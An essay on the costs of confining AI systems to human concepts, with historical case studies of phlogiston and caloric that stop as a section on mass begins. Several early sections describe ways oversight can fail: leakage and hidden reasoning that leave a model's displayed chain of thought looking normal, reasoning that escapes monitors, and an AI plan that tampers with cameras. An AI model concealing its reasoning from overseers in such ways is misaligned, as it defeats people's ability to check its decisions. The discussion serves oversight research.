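# The costs of confining a capable AI to human concepts

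## World models, concepts and ways to constrain them

A human-concept bottleneck is any requirement that an AI system's information pass through human concepts before it reaches a decision or a reader. Engineers impose such requirements because people can only check what they can follow. A hospital may want a diagnostic program to work from signs that its doctors recognise, and a company may want its software agents to write out their reasoning in English. The drawbacks depend on how well human concepts suit the task. If a system relies on distinctions that people have no words for, and those distinctions bear on the answer, the system will either lose them or use them where people can't see them.

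### World models and ontologies

A world model is the internal representation a system uses to predict what will happen. The 2026 survey *World Models* describes an agent that forms a compact representation of its surroundings and uses it to infer how they may change, including in response to its own actions. People have world models too. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), compared human and AI world models in a 2021 post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*.

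Alice has a cough. In the human's world model, she is "sick", a basic condition that behaves unpredictably. The AI's world model includes bacteria and where they live. Both models fit the cough, but the AI's model may well predict how long it lasts or who catches it next, which looks like noise in the human's model.

"Sick" and "bacterium" are concepts. *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, by the psychologist Susan Carey (2000), describes a concept as a unit of thought about the size of a word. A concept supports inference, so someone who learns that aardvarks are mammals can infer that they bear live young. It also refers to things in the world. An ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a world model uses to describe the world. Ontology mismatch occurs when two world models divide the world differently, so that their concepts do not match one to one. "Sick" has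 no single counterpart in the AI's model because it covers many infections as well as illnesses that involve no bacteria.

A mismatch between concepts is different from a disagreement about facts. Two people who argue over whether Alice is sick share the concept of sickness and disagree about Alice. But when a preschool child insists that cars are alive, Carey thinks it unlikely that the child has the adult's concept of life and is merely mistaken about cars. The child's "alive" is a different concept, and the child's belief is true of it, so more facts about cars would not settle the matter.

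Mismatches also come in degrees, as biologists find when they reconcile old classifications with new ones. *Reasoning over Taxonomic Change* (2014) analyzes six classifications of a group of weevils, with 54 concepts and 75 published statements of how those concepts relate. The existing names suffice when two concepts from different schemes coincide, when one contains the other, or when they exclude each other. But when concepts A and B partly overlap, they create three regions (A without B, B without A, and both together), and neither scheme has a ready name for them.

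Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in an AI's world model corresponds to a given human concept. A precise version of the search appears in the work of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a world model, with a robot vacuum cleaner as the illustration. Call the living room W. A camera turns the room into an input (write α for this step), and the first part of the network's computation, f₁, turns the input into internal activity. The network contains a world model M, here the robot's situation on a floor plan, if some simple function g can read M off the internal activity and the result agrees with what a modelling function φ gives when applied to the room itself:

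φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

A further condition excludes trivial cases. If an equally simple function could read the floor plan straight from the camera image, the network does not count as having learned the model, because the data already contained it. The definition covers only how the network represents the present state of the world. The effects of actions are left to later work.

The difficulty is specifying φ, because nobody has a mathematical description of a real living room. Li and colleagues suggest, as one option, restricting φ to functions that a person can understand, such as the judgements of human labellers. A search restricted in this way can only find concepts that people already have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, defines a concept more broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information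 that one can identify across contexts, whether or not people can name it. It adds that researchers have barely explored the concepts that matter to a network's computation but match no human category.

A machine concept is a distinction an AI uses for which people have no word or ready understanding. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any property that some function of the machine determines, from "the machine refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires". A likely example in the narrower sense comes from the game of Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised expert players. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suspect that behind the move lay a general pattern that people had not thought of and have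 yet to understand.

People can learn some machine concepts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* reasonably proposes testing whether a person has learned a concept by having them predict how it will apply to new examples. An alien concept is a machine concept that nobody can effectively translate into terms people understand. In practice, it may be hard to tell an alien concept from one that nobody has yet tried hard enough to teach.

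A familiar word can also hide a mismatch between a human concept and a machine's. Researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron, which they called the sentiment neuron, that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Li and colleagues treat it as a small world model, a model of the writer's state of mind. Hewitt and colleagues prefer a separate label, "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, because it overlaps with the human concept and probably differs from it in systematic ways that no one has mapped.

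### Two costs

A bottleneck prevents a program from using knowledge that the permitted concepts cannot express. For example, a program that may describe patients only as sick or well cannot use knowledge about bacteria to choose a drug. Its concept set is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out information needed for the task.

Hewitt and colleagues grant that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They argue that length is itself an obstacle. A speaker without the word "house" has to describe one each time, and cannot go on to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". So a fixed list of concepts blocks knowledge outright, while a language in which people can build new phrases hinders it by making some thoughts laborious to express.

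A bottleneck hides reasoning when it shows the permitted concepts but something else decides the answer. Such a system fails the standard given in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which is that the output should stay the same if the concepts do. If a program classifies a picture as an apple because the object is small and round, changing the background should not change the answer. If the answer changes, "small and round" was not the whole reason. This can happen through leakage, where a concept's representation carries information beyond what its label describes. For example, the number that represents "round" might also encode something about the background.

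A model's concept labels can mislead people even when its answers are right. In an example from *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), a model's concepts have Latin names, but "unum" (one) matches the human's zero and "nulla" (none) matches the human's one. The answers come out right because the model's concepts map consistently onto the human's, but someone who reads the labels will misunderstand every step.

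Training rewards right answers, so if the list of allowed concepts omits something that right answers require, any route that carries the missing information past the list will raise the score. A stricter list can therefore produce more hidden reasoning, which is more dangerous for oversight than blocked knowledge. Blocked knowledge tends to worsen performance, which people can measure, but hidden reasoning can leave both performance and the displayed reasoning looking normal, so people will believe they have checked how the model reached its answer.

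### Four places for the constraint

People can constrain an AI system to human concepts by restricting the variables it computes with, the medium it reasons in, what it reports, or which of its results they accept. These constraints have different drawbacks. Training a system freely and then searching it for familiar concepts does not constrain it.

Constraining the variables is the strictest option. For example, a concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of human-labelled concepts, then predicts its answer from them. If the list omits bacteria, later steps cannot add them. This option therefore has the highest risk of blocking knowledge, but it allows hidden reasoning only if the predicted concepts encode more information than their labels describe.

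Constraining the medium means having the system reason in words. A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only so much in a single step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input, much as a person writes out the working for a hard sum. Reasoning in words excludes far fewer ideas than a fixed list of concepts does. But the computation behind each word does not consist of words, so the model may have reasons that it never writes down. Developers can also abandon the constraint. Hashim cites a September 2026 report that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor.

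Another approach leaves the system's internals unconstrained and requires human terms only in its reports. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from a system that predicts what cameras will show if an AI carries out some plan. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The system's prediction depends on the tampering, but the predicted video does not reveal it, so the problem is how to train the system to report it. ARC sees the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. This approach lets the system use everything it has learned when it decides. The drawback is that reports leave out whatever cannot be translated into human terms, and a fluent report may have little to do with what drove the prediction.

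Finally, people can let a machine produce anything but accept only what somebody understands. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has moved in this direction for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI tools, which now make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or the area. Each submission therefore needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. A rule like this can keep out a correct result, but the loss is mostly delay, because the result can still be accepted once someone explains it. The explanation may also differ from how the machine reached the result, though for a proof that matters little.

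### The case for the constraint

People who cannot read a system's reasoning have to judge it largely by its behaviour, which is limited evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a system has a capability but not that it lacks one. Reasoning in human concepts gives the overseer something else to inspect. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that AI systems which "think" in human language let people watch for the intent to misbehave. They admit that some misbehaviour will get through, as it does with every other known method of oversight. That seems the right comparison, because even an imperfect bottleneck is worth having if it works better than what people would do without it.

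Shared concepts also let people correct a wrong step. An intervention sets a concept in a model to a chosen value, to see or change what the model then answers. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* describes support for user interventions as a key advantage of concept-based models. For example, a doctor who sees that a program has wrongly recorded a fever can correct the entry and get a new recommendation. If the program has no entry for fever, the doctor can't make that correction and can only accept or ignore the recommendation.

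People also use human concepts to set goals for an AI, such as helping Alice get well. If nothing in the system corresponds to "well", the instruction cannot guide it. Christiano is more hopeful, because people's concerns come in human terms. He thinks, though he says he is unsure, that ontology mismatch is not a fundamental obstacle to safety as long as people can otherwise compete with their AI. His reason is that events people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences that people do understand. If he is right, people could leave much untranslated and require human terms only for the consequences. His argument covers only safety, so it doesn't help a scientist who wants to understand the untranslated part for its own sake.

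The organisers of STOC mention a further reason for scientists to want understanding: authors who do not understand their own result are unlikely to be able to identify the natural next directions.

### What can happen to a concept

People revise their concepts, so a bottleneck that confines an AI to the current ones could hold it back. When a better theory arrives, people may keep a concept as it was, refine it, split it, merge it with another, or delete it.

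The philosopher Paul Thagard ranked conceptual changes from mild to radical, as Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022) describe in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*. At the mild end, people keep the concept of a whale and learn that whales eat sardines. More radical changes include adding new concepts, such as "narwhal", abandoning old distinctions, and moving a concept to another branch of the classification, as Darwin did when he classed humans as animals. The most radical change replaces the principle behind the whole classification. Thagard held that formal theories of belief revision, which model piecemeal changes to a set of beliefs, could capture only the mildest two kinds, new instances and new general rules. Bozdag and De Benedetto's system captures changes much further up the ranking, but it does so by revising concepts directly, which rather supports Thagard's point that a change of concepts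 is more than a change of beliefs.

Newton refined the concept of weight by changing it from a simple property of an object to a relation between objects. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) say in *On differentiation* that splitting a concept is probably the most common kind of change, and cite Joseph Black's separation of heat from temperature. Children also split concepts. Carey describes how the preschooler's "not alive" later divides into dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent. Galileo merged Aristotle's natural motion and violent motion into a single concept of motion. Chemists dropped the concept of phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off.

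These fates cause different problems for a bottleneck. Suppose a system has the better theory but must report in the older vocabulary. Where people would have kept or refined the concept, the old word is still mostly adequate. Where the theory splits the concept, the old word is too coarse, and a reader who sees "heat" cannot tell which of two quantities the system means. *Signature Entrenchment and Conceptual Changes in Automated Theory Repair* (2022), which concerns programs that repair faulty logical theories, gives a household example in which "cup" divides into "glass" and "mug". It also notes that contracting concepts loses information that a later expansion cannot recover.

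Mergers are worse than splits in one respect. A system that has merged natural and violent motion into one concept would still have to call every motion one or the other, although nothing in its own model corresponds to the difference. It would have to choose the label on some other ground, so the label would explain nothing about its answer. Phlogiston is an example of a deleted concept. Nothing contains phlogiston, so a system that must use the word can at best say something false that happens to lead to a good prediction. Splits mainly block knowledge, while mergers and deletions also invite hidden reasoning.

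### Kinds of evidence

The size of these costs is partly an empirical question, and the evidence comes from very different sources. The history of science includes cases in which people moved from a poorer vocabulary to a better one. These cases can show that useful knowledge sometimes did not fit the old terms, and how much of the old vocabulary survived. But they were changes from one human theory to another, and an AI's concepts may differ from people's in other ways. In alignment theory, researchers derive what follows from stated assumptions. They can find a failure this way before anyone has built a system that would suffer from it, but they cannot tell how often it will occur.

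Controlled experiments can measure what is lost by confining an AI to a list of concepts, because the experimenter can change the list and keep everything else fixed. They can also look for signs that the list is incomplete. For example, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, detect cases in which an unlisted concept relates the listed ones in ways that the existing ontology cannot make consistent. Most such work uses tasks for which people already know good concepts, which limits what it can show about concepts that people lack. Observing AI systems at work comes closest to the situation that matters, but many things vary at once, and usually nobody has an independent record of why a system gave a particular answer.

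## Historical evidence: phlogiston and caloric

Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning with phlogiston and heat with caloric, and modern science recognises neither substance. People used both concepts to organise a great deal of correct knowledge, and argued in print about whether to give them up. We can therefore take a fact that is now well established, try to state it in the old terms, and see what is missing.

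### How phlogiston explained burning

Georg Ernst Stahl, a German professor of medicine and chemistry, gave the phlogiston theory its standard form in the early 1700s. In his account, anything that burns contains phlogiston and releases it into the air. Ash is what remains of wood once the phlogiston has gone. A metal heated in air turns into a powder that chemists called a calx. They regarded this change as a kind of burning too, in which the metal gives up its phlogiston and leaves the calx behind. In this theory, the calx was the simple substance, and the metal was a compound of calx and phlogiston.

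The phlogiston theory explained why smelting needs charcoal. Charcoal burns almost entirely away, so Stahl's followers thought it was rich in phlogiston, which passed into a calx when the two were heated together and restored the metal. They also thought air could hold only so much phlogiston, so a candle under a glass jar went out when the air was full. Animals supposedly breathed phlogiston out, so a mouse under the jar would die for the same reason. The theory thus grouped burning, calcination, smelting and breathing together, as modern chemists still do. But it reversed the direction of transfer, because a burning substance takes up oxygen rather than releasing phlogiston.

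The philosopher Philip Kitcher compared the two vocabularies in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978). The table follows his comparison and adds smelting.

| What the chemist does | In phlogiston terms | In modern terms |
|---|---|---|
| Heats a metal in air | The metal becomes a calx, and the air takes up phlogiston | The metal becomes an oxide, and the air loses oxygen |
| Heats a calx with charcoal | The calx takes phlogiston from the charcoal and becomes metal | The charcoal takes oxygen from the oxide and leaves metal |
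| Heats the red calx of mercury alone | The calx takes phlogiston from the air, leaving mercury and "dephlogisticated air" | Mercury oxide breaks up into mercury and oxygen |
| Pours strong acid on a metal | The metal yields a salt and "inflammable air" | The metal and acid yield a salt and hydrogen |

Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist, called oxygen "dephlogisticated air." On 1 August 1774 he used a twelve-inch lens to focus sunlight onto the red calx of mercury and collected the gas that came off. His account, reprinted with notes in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, describes his surprise at how vigorously a candle burned in it. The following March he put a mouse in a small vessel of the gas. He would have expected it to last a quarter of an hour in common air, but it lasted half an hour and then recovered by the fire. Phlogiston theory led him to conclude that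 a gas that supports burning so well must have a lot of room for phlogiston, and so must contain very little to begin with.

Priestley's concepts had delayed him, partly through the test he used. He graded samples of air by adding one measure of "nitrous air" (nitric oxide) to two measures of the sample and seeing how far the mixture shrank over water. These proportions suited common air, which he took to be the best air possible. The notes in *Elements and Atoms* explain that the test leaves about 1.8 measures of gas with common air and 1.5 with pure oxygen, because in pure oxygen the nitric oxide runs out long before the oxygen does. Priestley saw a result close to the usual one and concluded that he had common air. He still believed this even when a candle burned in the leftover gas, where it should have gone out. Only the experiment with the mouse made him suspect that the gas was something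 better, and further tests with nitrous air then convinced him.

Vocabulary also caused Priestley a smaller puzzle. Chemists called the same red powder "mercurius calcinatus" when they made it by heating mercury in air and "red precipitate" when they made it with nitric acid. Priestley treated the two preparations as different substances and could not see why both gave the same gas.

### Reporting a gain as a loss

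Suppose a chemist heats 200.6 g of mercury in air until all of it has become red calx. The calx weighs 216.6 g. A modern chemist says that the mercury has combined with 16.0 g of oxygen. In Stahl's terms the mercury has lost its phlogiston, which gives:

mercury = calx + phlogiston

200.6 g = 216.6 g + phlogiston

phlogiston = −16.0 g

A chemist using the old vocabulary can report both balance readings but has trouble saying what the 16.0 g gain is the weight of. If calcination may be described only as a loss of phlogiston, the chemist has to report the gain as a loss of minus 16 grams.

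A small number of chemists did accept that phlogiston had negative weight. Others did something more sensible, according to the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*. They granted that the metal takes something from the air and held that it gives up phlogiston as well:

mercury − phlogiston + something = calx

If the metal loses *p* grams of phlogiston as it becomes calx, it must also gain 16.0 + *p* grams of something else. Weighing the metal and the calx gives only the net gain of 16.0 grams, so any value of *p* fits the measurements.

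The English chemist Henry Cavendish proposed in 1784 that a body gains water when it loses phlogiston. He noted that this comes to the same thing as adding dephlogisticated air. Modern figures, which Cavendish did not have, fit his proposal. Hydrogen weighing 2.0 g combines with 16.0 g of oxygen to make 18.0 g of water. If phlogiston weighs what hydrogen weighs, 200.6 g of mercury that loses 2.0 g of phlogiston and gains 18.0 g of water ends up at 216.6 g, exactly as if it had gained 16.0 g of oxygen. Cavendish thought it would be very hard to decide between the two theories by experiment, and he stayed with phlogiston.

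In Paris, Antoine Lavoisier had approached the question by weighing. He chose the calx of mercury because moderate heat turns it back into metal without charcoal, which would have confused the result. His *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle which Combines with Metals* reports that heating one *once* (576 grains) of the calx yielded 522 grains of mercury and 78 cubic *pouces* of gas, about a litre and a half. He attributed the whole loss of 54 grains to the gas. That is 9.4% of the calx, while the modern figure is 7.4%, so he probably failed to recover some of the mercury. When he heated the same calx with charcoal, he got "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), which put out candles and killed animals. He inferred that fixed air was the gas from the calx combined with charcoal. On this account, charcoal restores a metal by removing gas from the calx and does not need to supply phlogiston.

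Lavoisier did not get the new concept from his measurements alone. In the memoir he read to the Academy in April 1775, he concluded that metals absorb ordinary air, whole and unaltered. He revised this in 1778 to say that they absorb the purest portion of the air. In 1775 he lacked the distinction within "air" that the revised conclusion required.

Much of what chemists knew can be stated in phlogiston terms without loss. For example, they could rank metals by how readily they burn, whether they described the metals at the top as "richer in phlogiston" or as having "a greater affinity for oxygen". The old terms also helped chemists discover new facts. In 1783 Priestley, who then believed that inflammable air was phlogiston itself, predicted that a calx heated in it would turn back into metal. He heated lead calx in the gas with a burning lens, and it turned into lead. But he had done the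 experiment over water, so he missed that the reaction produces water. Lavoisier argued that the calx must have lost weight and that the lost matter had joined with the gas. When Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury, he found the water.

Other facts do not fit Stahl's terms at all. Mercury is simple and its calx is compound, but his theory has them the other way round. Also, the 16.0 g that the mercury gains on heating is the same 16.0 g that comes off as gas when the calx breaks up. Given the conservation of weight in chemical reactions, which physicists later qualified, this is strong evidence of what a calx consists of. Cavendish's version of the theory could accommodate it, but only by giving up the idea that calcination is simply a loss of phlogiston and by adding a quantity that the weighings did not determine.

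So a vocabulary can make it impossible to express a decisive quantity, but only for someone who has to keep to it. The phlogiston chemists didn't have to, and could add a phrase such as "and gains water". A program could be confined more strictly. Suppose it has to predict the weight of a calx by subtracting one number, labelled "phlogiston lost", from the weight of the metal. If its designers require the number to be positive, it will always be wrong, because the calx weighs more than the metal. If they allow any number, it will learn in training to enter −16.0 for this much mercury, and its predictions will be excellent. The number labelled as a loss of phlogiston would then record how much oxygen the metal had gained. This is a very simple form of leakage, and nobody who looked only at the predictions would notice it.

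### What "dephlogisticated air" referred to

Priestley reported that he had breathed dephlogisticated air, meaning "air without its phlogiston", and that his chest felt light afterwards. He had certainly breathed something, and what he wrote about it seems to be true, even though, if there is no phlogiston, the name seems to refer to nothing and everything he wrote about dephlogisticated air seems to be false or empty.

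Kitcher solves this by giving up the assumption that a word refers to the same thing each time someone uses it. Each use has a history that leads back to an event in which somebody either encountered a thing or picked it out by a description. When Priestley first concluded that his new gas was dephlogisticated air, he was relying on Stahl's description of phlogiston as the substance that burning bodies emit. Nothing fits that description, so this use refers to nothing and the conclusion is false. When he later reported how the mice fared in dephlogisticated air, he was relying on his experience with the gas in the vessel, so that use refers to oxygen and the report is true. Even "phlogiston" has some successful uses on this account. For a time Priestley and the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan identified phlogiston with inflammable air, and when they recorded the gas's properties under the name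 "phlogiston", they were describing hydrogen.

Kitcher decides between the two readings of a sentence by asking which makes the speaker's reasoning most intelligible, given what the speaker believed and had seen. He calls the set of events that normally give rise to a community's uses of a term the term's "reference potential". A term is theory-laden if this set contains events of different kinds, because its users are then relying on a hypothesis that all the events involved the same thing. For "dephlogisticated air", the hypothesis was that the gas from the red calx is what remains when phlogiston leaves the air.

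Kitcher argues that giving the gas a neutral new name would not have helped Priestley for long, because using a name for more than one sample commits the user to some theory. If Priestley had heated a second batch of calx and used the new name again, he would have been assuming that the method always yields the same gas.

Kitcher was arguing against the view, which he found in Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, that scientists on either side of a revolution cannot fully state their disagreements in each other's language. His account does well against that view, since Lavoisier plainly did understand Priestley. Its weak point is classifying individual uses of a term. Priestley went on to ask how the new gas came to be "so much dephlogisticated", and his use of the word seems to depend on both the gas in the vessel and Stahl's description. Kitcher concedes that one cannot always tell which event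 fixed what a particular use refers to.

Phlogiston chemists treated "the gas from the red calx" and "air without phlogiston" as interchangeable, so when they misidentified what a colleague was talking about, the colleague would have made the same mistake. Lavoisier could separate the two descriptions because he had another account of the gas and because Priestley had stated his hypothesis openly. Reports that use a discarded concept can therefore contain truths, but only someone with better concepts can reliably extract them. When an AI has the better concepts but reports in human ones, its reader, like Priestley's colleagues, lacks the concepts needed to do this.

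### What chemistry lost with phlogiston

Chang argues that the choice between phlogiston and oxygen was much closer than most accounts allow, because Lavoisier's system had serious errors of its own. Lavoisier believed that oxygen made acids acidic, and he coined its name to mean "acid-generator". He therefore expected to find oxygen in muriatic acid (hydrochloric acid, which is only hydrogen and chlorine), and his table of simple substances included a "muriatic radical", meaning whatever would remain once the oxygen was removed. He also held that the heat of a fire comes out of oxygen gas as it combines with the fuel, although gunpowder burns well without oxygen gas.

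In one case, the acid theory made the new vocabulary worse than the old. In 1774 the chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele treated muriatic acid with a manganese mineral and obtained a poisonous yellow-green gas, which he called "dephlogisticated muriatic acid". The gas is chlorine, which is what remains of muriatic acid when the hydrogen is removed, so Scheele's name was right if "phlogiston" is read as hydrogen. Lavoisier's followers renamed it "oxygenated muriatic acid", although it contains no oxygen. The error lasted a generation, until the English chemist Humphry Davy argued successfully that chlorine is an element.

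Chang thinks that chemists dropped phlogiston too early. According to a Chemistry World review of his book *Is Water H2O?* (2012), he holds that the theory in effect came back under other names. One is energy, since many chemists took up oxygen to explain weights but kept phlogiston to explain what would now come under energy. Another is the electron. Modern chemists say that a metal gives up electrons when it turns into an oxide, so in a sense it does lose something, as Stahl had said. Chang concludes from the episode, according to Martin Kusch's *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (2015), that science progresses better if it maintains several incommensurable "systems of practice" for the same part of nature.

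The chlorine case is good evidence that a change of vocabulary can discard something true. The claims about energy and electrons are more speculative. A chemist in 1800 who kept the word "phlogiston" would not have known which of its many roles to keep, and physicists reached both concepts by other routes. A word that meant hydrogen to some and the matter of fire to others might even have slowed them down. Chang's own history also shows that the older ideas cannot all have vanished at once. Many people who needed phlogiston for some purpose kept using it, and he lists two dozen chemists and natural philosophers who held out against Lavoisier's system, compromised with it, or attacked it afresh.

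A study of word use gives some independent evidence of how quickly the change happened. Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026), in *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks*, analysed 2,337 texts published by the Royal Society between the 1750s and the 1800s that contained terms relevant to the discovery of oxygen. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, sorted each decade's vocabulary into six topics. In the 1780s the relevant topic centred on "air", with "acid" among its main words. By the 1800s it centred on "acid". "Calx" and "phlogiston" had dropped out, and "oxygen" had come in, but only at the edge. This fits a gradual replacement in which Lavoisier's mistaken theory of acids played a large part.

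The result appears when the model processes each decade separately, but the topic labels stay much the same when each decade's sample includes all the earlier texts. The texts are all in English, so Lavoisier's own papers are missing. Word counts can show when a term fell out of use, but not whether any knowledge was lost with it.

Chemists did not return to phlogiston even after much of Lavoisier's system had collapsed. Chang explains this by what chemists wanted a concept to do. Stahl's phlogiston was a "principle", a substance that gives other substances a property such as combustibility. But chemists increasingly thought of matter as units that keep their weight as they combine and separate. A principle of uncertain weight did not fit that scheme, even if it was useful in other ways.

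### Heat as a fluid

Lavoisier rejected phlogiston but kept caloric, another doubtful substance, which he listed near the top of his table of simple substances, next to light. According to the caloric theory, heat is a weightless fluid whose particles repel one another. It flows from hot bodies to cold ones, and nothing creates or destroys it. Some of the caloric in a body is free and makes the body warm. The rest is latent, or bound to the matter, so melting ice can absorb heat without getting warmer.

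The theory is easy to calculate with because it treats caloric as conserved. If someone mixes a kilogram of water at 80 °C with a kilogram at 20 °C, the caloric that leaves the hot water enters the cold, and both end up at 50 °C. A modern physicist gets the same temperature and says that about 126 kJ of energy has moved.

The theory's most impressive success concerned the speed of sound. Isaac Newton had derived a formula for it from the pressure *P* and density *ρ* of the air:

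c = √(P/ρ)

At 0 °C and normal atmospheric pressure this gives √(101,325 / 1.293), or about 280 m/s. The true figure is about 331 m/s. Newton's formula assumes that the air stays at the same temperature while the wave compresses it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that compression turns latent caloric into free caloric and so warms the air, and that the wave passes too quickly for the caloric to escape. The warming raises the pressure further, which makes the air stiffer and the sound faster. In the correction that he published in 1816, the pressure is multiplied by *γ*, the ratio between the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure and at constant volume. For air *γ* is about 1.4:

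c = √(γP/ρ) = √(1.4 × 101,325 / 1.293) ≈ 331 m/s

Physicists still use this formula.

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used caloric to work out the limits of steam engines. He thought caloric drove an engine as water drives a mill, by falling from the hot boiler to the cold condenser without any being lost. His main result was that no engine working between two given temperatures can get more work from the same caloric than a reversible one, meaning one that can run equally well backwards and pump caloric up to the boiler. A better engine could drive the reversible one backwards, returning all the caloric to the boiler with work left over. The pair could repeat this forever, and Carnot took perpetual motion to be impossible.

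Evidence against the conserved fluid was by then a quarter of a century old. Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, had supervised the boring of cannon in Munich and noticed how hot the metal became. In an experiment that he described to the Royal Society in 1798, horses turned a blunt borer against a metal cylinder surrounded by about 8.5 kg of cold water. After two and a half hours the water boiled. Heating it had taken some three million joules, and the friction kept producing heat for as long as the horses kept walking. Rumford also found that the metal chips had the same capacity for heat as solid metal, which counted against the explanation that chips hold less caloric and release the surplus as the borer cuts them. He concluded that heat could not be a material substance, because an isolated body could supply it without limit.

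Friction could still be squeezing caloric out in some other way, and no experiment of finite length could show that the supply was endless. But some people grew wary of the word "caloric". Chang describes how the astronomer William Herschel detected infrared rays from the sun in 1800 and called them rays of caloric. Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, advised him to write "radiant heat" instead, to avoid endorsing a French system of chemistry that Herschel had probably never examined. Herschel replied that the new term expressed his meaning extremely well. He could give up the old one without losing anything because his discovery didn't depend on heat being a fluid.

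Carnot's argument did depend on the assumption that heat is conserved. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of work produces, and in 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius reconciled those measurements with Carnot's theory. Clausius kept the claims that an engine needs heat to pass from hot to cold and that no engine is more efficient than a reversible one working between the same temperatures. He discarded the claim that all the heat reaches the cold side. If an ideal engine takes 1,000 J from a boiler at 100 °C and its condenser is at 0 °C, all 1,000 J reaches the condenser in Carnot's theory. In Clausius's theory, 268 J turns into work and only 732 J reaches the condenser.

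Carnot's proof fails if engines consume heat, because a better engine driving a reversible one backwards need not leave any work over. The two engines might only move heat from the condenser to the boiler without any outside work, and the ban on perpetual motion without a source of energy does not exclude that. To recover Carnot's conclusion, Clausius had to add the principle that heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one by itself.

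The quantity that passes through Carnot's engine unchanged is what Clausius later named entropy. For heat entering or leaving a body at a steady temperature, it is the heat divided by the absolute temperature. The boiler supplies 1,000 J at 373 K and the condenser receives 732 J at 273 K, so about 2.68 J/K of entropy leaves the boiler and the same amount enters the condenser. When the hot and cold water mix, energy is conserved but entropy rises by about 36 J/K. "Caloric" had therefore covered both energy, which is conserved in the mixing vessel, and entropy, which is conserved in the ideal engine. The theory's success in both cases encouraged people to believe in a single fluid that was conserved everywhere.

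### Did the successes depend on the false parts?

Scientific realists hold that a theory's success is a reason to think that it is approximately true and that its central terms refer to real things. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued against this inference by listing theories, including those of phlogiston and caloric, that had succeeded even though their central terms, according to current science, refer to nothing.

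Stathis Psillos replied in 1994 with a detailed study of how physicists moved from caloric to thermodynamics. He asked which claims the caloric theory's successes had required. Laplace's correction assumes that the sound wave passes too quickly for heat to escape, and it works whether or not heat is a fluid. Psillos argued that the same holds for the theory's other successes, and that leading scientists had been cautious about claiming that heat was a fluid. Lavoisier and Laplace had stated in 1783 that their measurements of heat did not depend on that claim. On this view, physicists kept the claims that the successes depended on and discarded only those that had not contributed to them.

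Chang disagreed in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2003). He argued that the belief that caloric was a material substance, which physicists later rejected, had been central to what the theory explained. For example, the theory explained the expansion of heated gases by the repulsion between particles of caloric. Chang also did not accept that Lavoisier was cautious. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, he treated Lavoisier's cautious remarks as lip service of a kind common among scientists of the time, and pointed out that caloric fills the first chapter of Lavoisier's textbook.

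Part of this dispute is about whether a result depended on caloric for its derivation or for its discovery. Psillos is right that someone today can derive Laplace's formula without caloric. But Laplace found it by thinking about where the caloric went, and Psillos's reconstruction does not show that Laplace would have found it otherwise. Carnot's theorem is a harder case for Psillos, because the published proof used the conservation of heat as a premise and Clausius had to find a replacement. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, are nearer to Psillos's position. They reconstruct the classifications in the old and new theories and find substantial structural continuity, both from phlogiston to oxygen and from caloric to the kinetic theory of heat. That continuity would explain how a theory could be wrong about what exists and still get so many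 relations right. But identifying it requires the later theory, so nobody in 1824 could have told which parts of Carnot's book would last.

A wrong concept can therefore predict well until someone uses it outside its domain, and its record inside the domain gives little warning that it will fail. People who tested the caloric theory by mixing hot and cold water could have done so for centuries without finding a fault, because mixing involves almost no mechanical work. The fault appeared when Rumford, who had gone to Munich to reform an army, used horses to drive a machine that ground metal.

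## Historical evidence: mass and species

Chemists stopped using the word "phlogiston", so anyone who compares an old textbook with a new one can see that they dropped the concept. Physicists kept the word "mass" when relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, and biologists kept "species" after Darwin. Scientists now draw different inferences from both words than they used to, but a reader can't tell this from the words alone.

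### How one quantity became two

Newton's *Principia* (1687) opens by defining mass as the quantity of matter in a body, which depends on its density and volume. In Newton's mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and the force needed to accelerate it is the same mass times the acceleration. A body's mass is the same for every observer, and when two bodies join, their masses add up.

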